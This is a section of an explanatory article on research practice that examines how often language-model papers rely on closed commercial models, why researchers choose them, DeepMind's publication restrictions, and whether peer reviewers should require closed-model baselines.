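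### How often papers rely on closed models

Closed models are common even in the field that studies language models most closely. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, 2026) examined 74,029 papers from the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional body for research on language and computing. They used an AI model to identify which models each paper used, and found it 94.6% accurate when they checked a sample by hand. Of the papers published from 2023 to June 2026, 47.8% used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 53.6% used an open-weight model, and some used both.

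OpenAI's models appeared in 95% of the papers that used a closed model. About a third of those papers used at least one model that its provider had since shut down, and in 1,348 papers, every closed model used from the three companies had been shut down. Authors gave an exact snapshot in only 14% of their mentions of closed models, so readers often can't tell which version of "GPT-4" a result is about.

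Other fields show a different pattern. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) covered all the sciences and found that 78% of the models researchers adopted from 2019 onwards were open. But it counted every kind of foundation model, and image models accounted for most of the use. From 2020 to 2023, use of closed models grew by 423% a year from a low base, compared with 24% for open ones.

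The most recent figures suggest that closed language models' share of research use is falling. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, identified 157,446 papers that used a language model in their research. Among papers that relied on a single family of models, the share using OpenAI's GPT fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026, while the share using open-weight models reached 44.0%.

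Many researchers may have chosen a good model that was easy to get where they worked. Dunivin does not think scientists have turned to open models on principle. Chinese models accounted for 60.5% of the open-weight use in these single-family papers, while the share of papers using Meta's Llama fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6%. After adjusting for date and subject, researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open-weight model.

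This matters for research on emergence because half of the single-family papers that used an open-weight model used Alibaba's Qwen, and Qwen models can behave unusually, as the experiments with random rewards showed. Researchers who test a new training method only on Qwen could easily mistake a peculiarity of that family for a general fact about language models. Dong and colleagues make a similar point about OpenAI, whose products have shaped much of what the field believes about language models.

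### Money, employers and fame

Cost affects which models researchers choose, but it doesn't always favour open ones. Dong and colleagues found that countries where the share of papers using open-weight language models was 10 percentage points higher had 20–33% higher GDP per person, depending on the year. The share using closed models had the weakest link to wealth. A likely reason is that researchers can pay for a few thousand API calls without owning any hardware. These are correlations, but they suggest that a rule against closed models could hurt poorer research groups most.

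Researchers who use open weights mostly use small models. In Dong and colleagues' data, the median open-weight model had 8 billion parameters. Use of models with more than 70 billion parameters was also the most concentrated in a few institutions. On a scale from 0 (equal use across institutions) to 1 (all use at one institution), its concentration was 0.90 in 2026, compared with 0.82 to 0.83 for closed models and small open ones. If an ability appears only in models with more than 50 billion parameters, most of these studies could not have detected it.

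Companies took part in much of the research that required weights. Miller and colleagues found that 87% of the papers had at least one author from a university, 50% had at least one from a company, and 35% were written jointly by both. Working with industry therefore doesn't prevent researchers from studying a model's internals. Universities may be overrepresented, because academics publish more of their work than companies do.

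People in industry may still prefer commercial models. *Early Reflections on How Large Language Models are Reshaping Software Engineering Research* (2026) reports that, at a leading software engineering conference, 40.5% of recent papers on language models in the industrial practice track used only commercial models, compared with 21.2% in the research track. The paper describes the lower figure as encouraging for science, but raises the possibility that academics are now studying different tools from those that working programmers use.

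None of these studies measured the effect of company funding. Dong and colleagues suggest tracing it through the acknowledgements in papers, where authors thank companies for grants and free computing time. It is plausible but unproven that a company's funding steers researchers towards its models or away from awkward questions about them.

Employers can also stop researchers from publishing. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that the new rules included a six-month embargo on some papers and a requirement for several approvals. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*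 (2025) quotes one researcher: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Google researchers introduced the Transformer, now a standard design, in 2017.

Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays allegations that the company held back work showing that its own models performed worse than others, as well as work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. If they are right, outsiders see a biased sample of what DeepMind's scientists have found, which is a more serious problem for science than a six-month delay. Google's 2023 paper on the translations in PaLM's training data undermined a popular claim about the company's own model, and a company that blocked unflattering results might not publish such a paper today. But the allegations come from unnamed people through one newspaper, and nobody has counted how many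 papers DeepMind delayed or blocked.

Companies also decide which subjects outsiders can ask their models about. Dong and colleagues point out that Anthropic and OpenAI restrict requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. There are good safety reasons for this, but most outsiders therefore can't test when closed models acquire dangerous knowledge. The filters can also block harmless research on the same subjects.

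It is harder to tell whether researchers choose famous products for their fame or their quality. GPT had few serious rivals in 2023, so its early dominance may be weak evidence of researchers' preferences, and its share fell quickly once alternatives appeared. Trišović and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in the size of the model used was associated with 1.2 times as many citations, after controlling for year and field. This may be because large, well-known models impress editors and readers, or because better-funded groups use larger models and do more influential work for other reasons.

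Researchers have much better data on which models people use than on why they use them. A stronger study would follow the same research groups before and after a company released a model's weights to see whether their research questions changed.

### Should reviewers ask for closed models?

Peer reviewers can add to these pressures. Researchers who propose a new method usually compare it with a *baseline*, an existing system whose performance readers already know. If reviewers expect a comparison with the latest GPT, authors have to include one even if they learn little from it.

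Anna Rogers, who later co-wrote the paper that sorted out the definitions of emergence, objected to this practice a month after GPT-4 came out. She wrote *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* (Rogers, 2023) mainly for junior researchers, with feedback from nine colleagues. She proposed a rule, which Willison quotes: "That which is not open and reasonably reproducible cannot be considered a requisite baseline."

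The word "requisite" matters because authors could still compare their work with GPT-4, but reviewers could not insist on it. Researchers had long treated BERT as a more or less universal baseline, and anyone could download it to check a comparison. Rogers argued that closed models should not take over that role, because researchers can't study them meaningfully.

ACL Rolling Review, the ACL's reviewing service, has adopted much of this position. It tells reviewers to ask for a comparison with a closed model only if it "directly bears on the claim the authors are making". If the authors claim that their system translates better than any other, it is fair to ask how it compares with a leading commercial product, but a GPT score has no bearing on a claim that certain attention heads produce an ability in Pythia. According to the guidance, comparisons with closed models may be meaningless because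 of contamination and the general lack of information about these models. The guidance also rejects the assumption that researchers can only ask scientific questions about the "best" models.

Authors can report reviewers who make unreasonable requests of this kind. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026) describes an optional tool that, since May 2026, has let reviewers paste in a draft review and check it for such requests. A separate ACL policy encourages authors who need language models for their research to use "ethically-sourced and open models". But the ACL doesn't forbid closed models, and 57–63% of papers at its three main conferences since 2023 have used a closed model.

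In March 2026, Michaelov and colleagues knew of no other policy on the study of closed models at any research venue. Many conferences have general rules on reproducibility, and the best known is the checklist of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a list of what authors must disclose with each paper, such as their algorithm, experimental set-up and statistics. These disclosures help readers see what the authors did, but a perfectly described experiment can still depend on a model that nobody else can inspect.

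Dong and colleagues found that no major checklist asks authors whether they accessed a hosted model through the company's own API, a cloud provider or a reseller, even though these can offer different versions under the same name. Dong and colleagues want authors to report this, along with whether the company plans to retire the model, how others could check the work afterwards, and what it cost. To prepare for a model's retirement, authors could publish its raw outputs or report results from an open-weight substitute.

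Researchers disagree somewhat about how strictly reviewers should apply such rules. Michaelov and colleagues say reviewers should be able to reject a paper that doesn't deal with the problems of closed models and limit its conclusions accordingly. Dong and colleagues want reviewers to treat their checklist as a reporting requirement, not as grounds for rejection, partly to protect researchers with little money.

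The right answer probably depends on what the authors claim. A paper that reports how a version of GPT identified by date answered a set of questions can be useful even after that version is no longer available, but a claim that the ability was untrained needs evidence about the training data, which a completed checklist can't replace.

Choosing an open model doesn't make a study reproducible either. Baltes and colleagues cite a review of 85 software engineering papers, 18 of which used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five of the 18 had shared enough to run the experiment, and none of the original results could be fully reproduced. Most attempts failed because materials were missing, before any change in the model could matter. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes et al., 2025) examined 640 papers and found that the badges some conferences award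 for shared materials often show that the files exist but not that they work.

### Would science fall behind?

If researchers avoid closed models, they may study outdated systems. Dong and colleagues criticize how much their field depends on a few companies, but they consider using the newest models legitimate and often necessary. Sometimes the new model is itself the object of study.

Scientists already use models well behind the frontier. Trišović and colleagues found that the average model built in 2024 was 6.9 times larger than the average model scientists adopted. In every field, researchers tended to use models that were at least three years old when their papers appeared.

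Cost, technical difficulty and habit are more likely explanations for this gap than avoidance of closed models. Many tasks, such as sorting microscope images, also don't need a huge model. Nearly three-quarters of the models scientists adopted in 2024 had fewer than 1 billion parameters, although much larger open-weight models were already available. The best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only a few months on general measures of ability.

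The worry is more serious for groups that can't afford to run a large open-weight model. Without closed models, they might have to study an 8-billion-parameter model and miss abilities that appear only in larger ones. Michaelov and colleagues reply that hosting services now offer cheap access to open-weight models, and that easy access has little value if researchers can't draw reliable conclusions. That is a good reply for research on how models work, but not for a study of what one product can do.

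Rogers's rule allows both kinds of research, since it limits only what reviewers can demand. Baltes and colleagues go further and recommend that studies include an open model as a baseline, which researchers can use alongside a commercial one. In Dunivin's data for 2026, 87.2% of the papers that used several model families already included an open-weight one and 64.6% included GPT, so more than half must have included both.

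Using both kinds of model works well for finding out whether an ability exists and how something like it might work, but not how the closed model acquired the ability. Conferences can't make companies release training data, but they can decide which claims to accept. ACL Rolling Review already tells reviewers to object when authors present speculation as a conclusion. Under that standard, a company could publish evidence that its model has a new ability, but unless it also gave evidence about the training, it would have to label as conjecture the claim that nobody taught the model that ability. Companies can avoid this scrutiny by announcing new abilities on their own websites.
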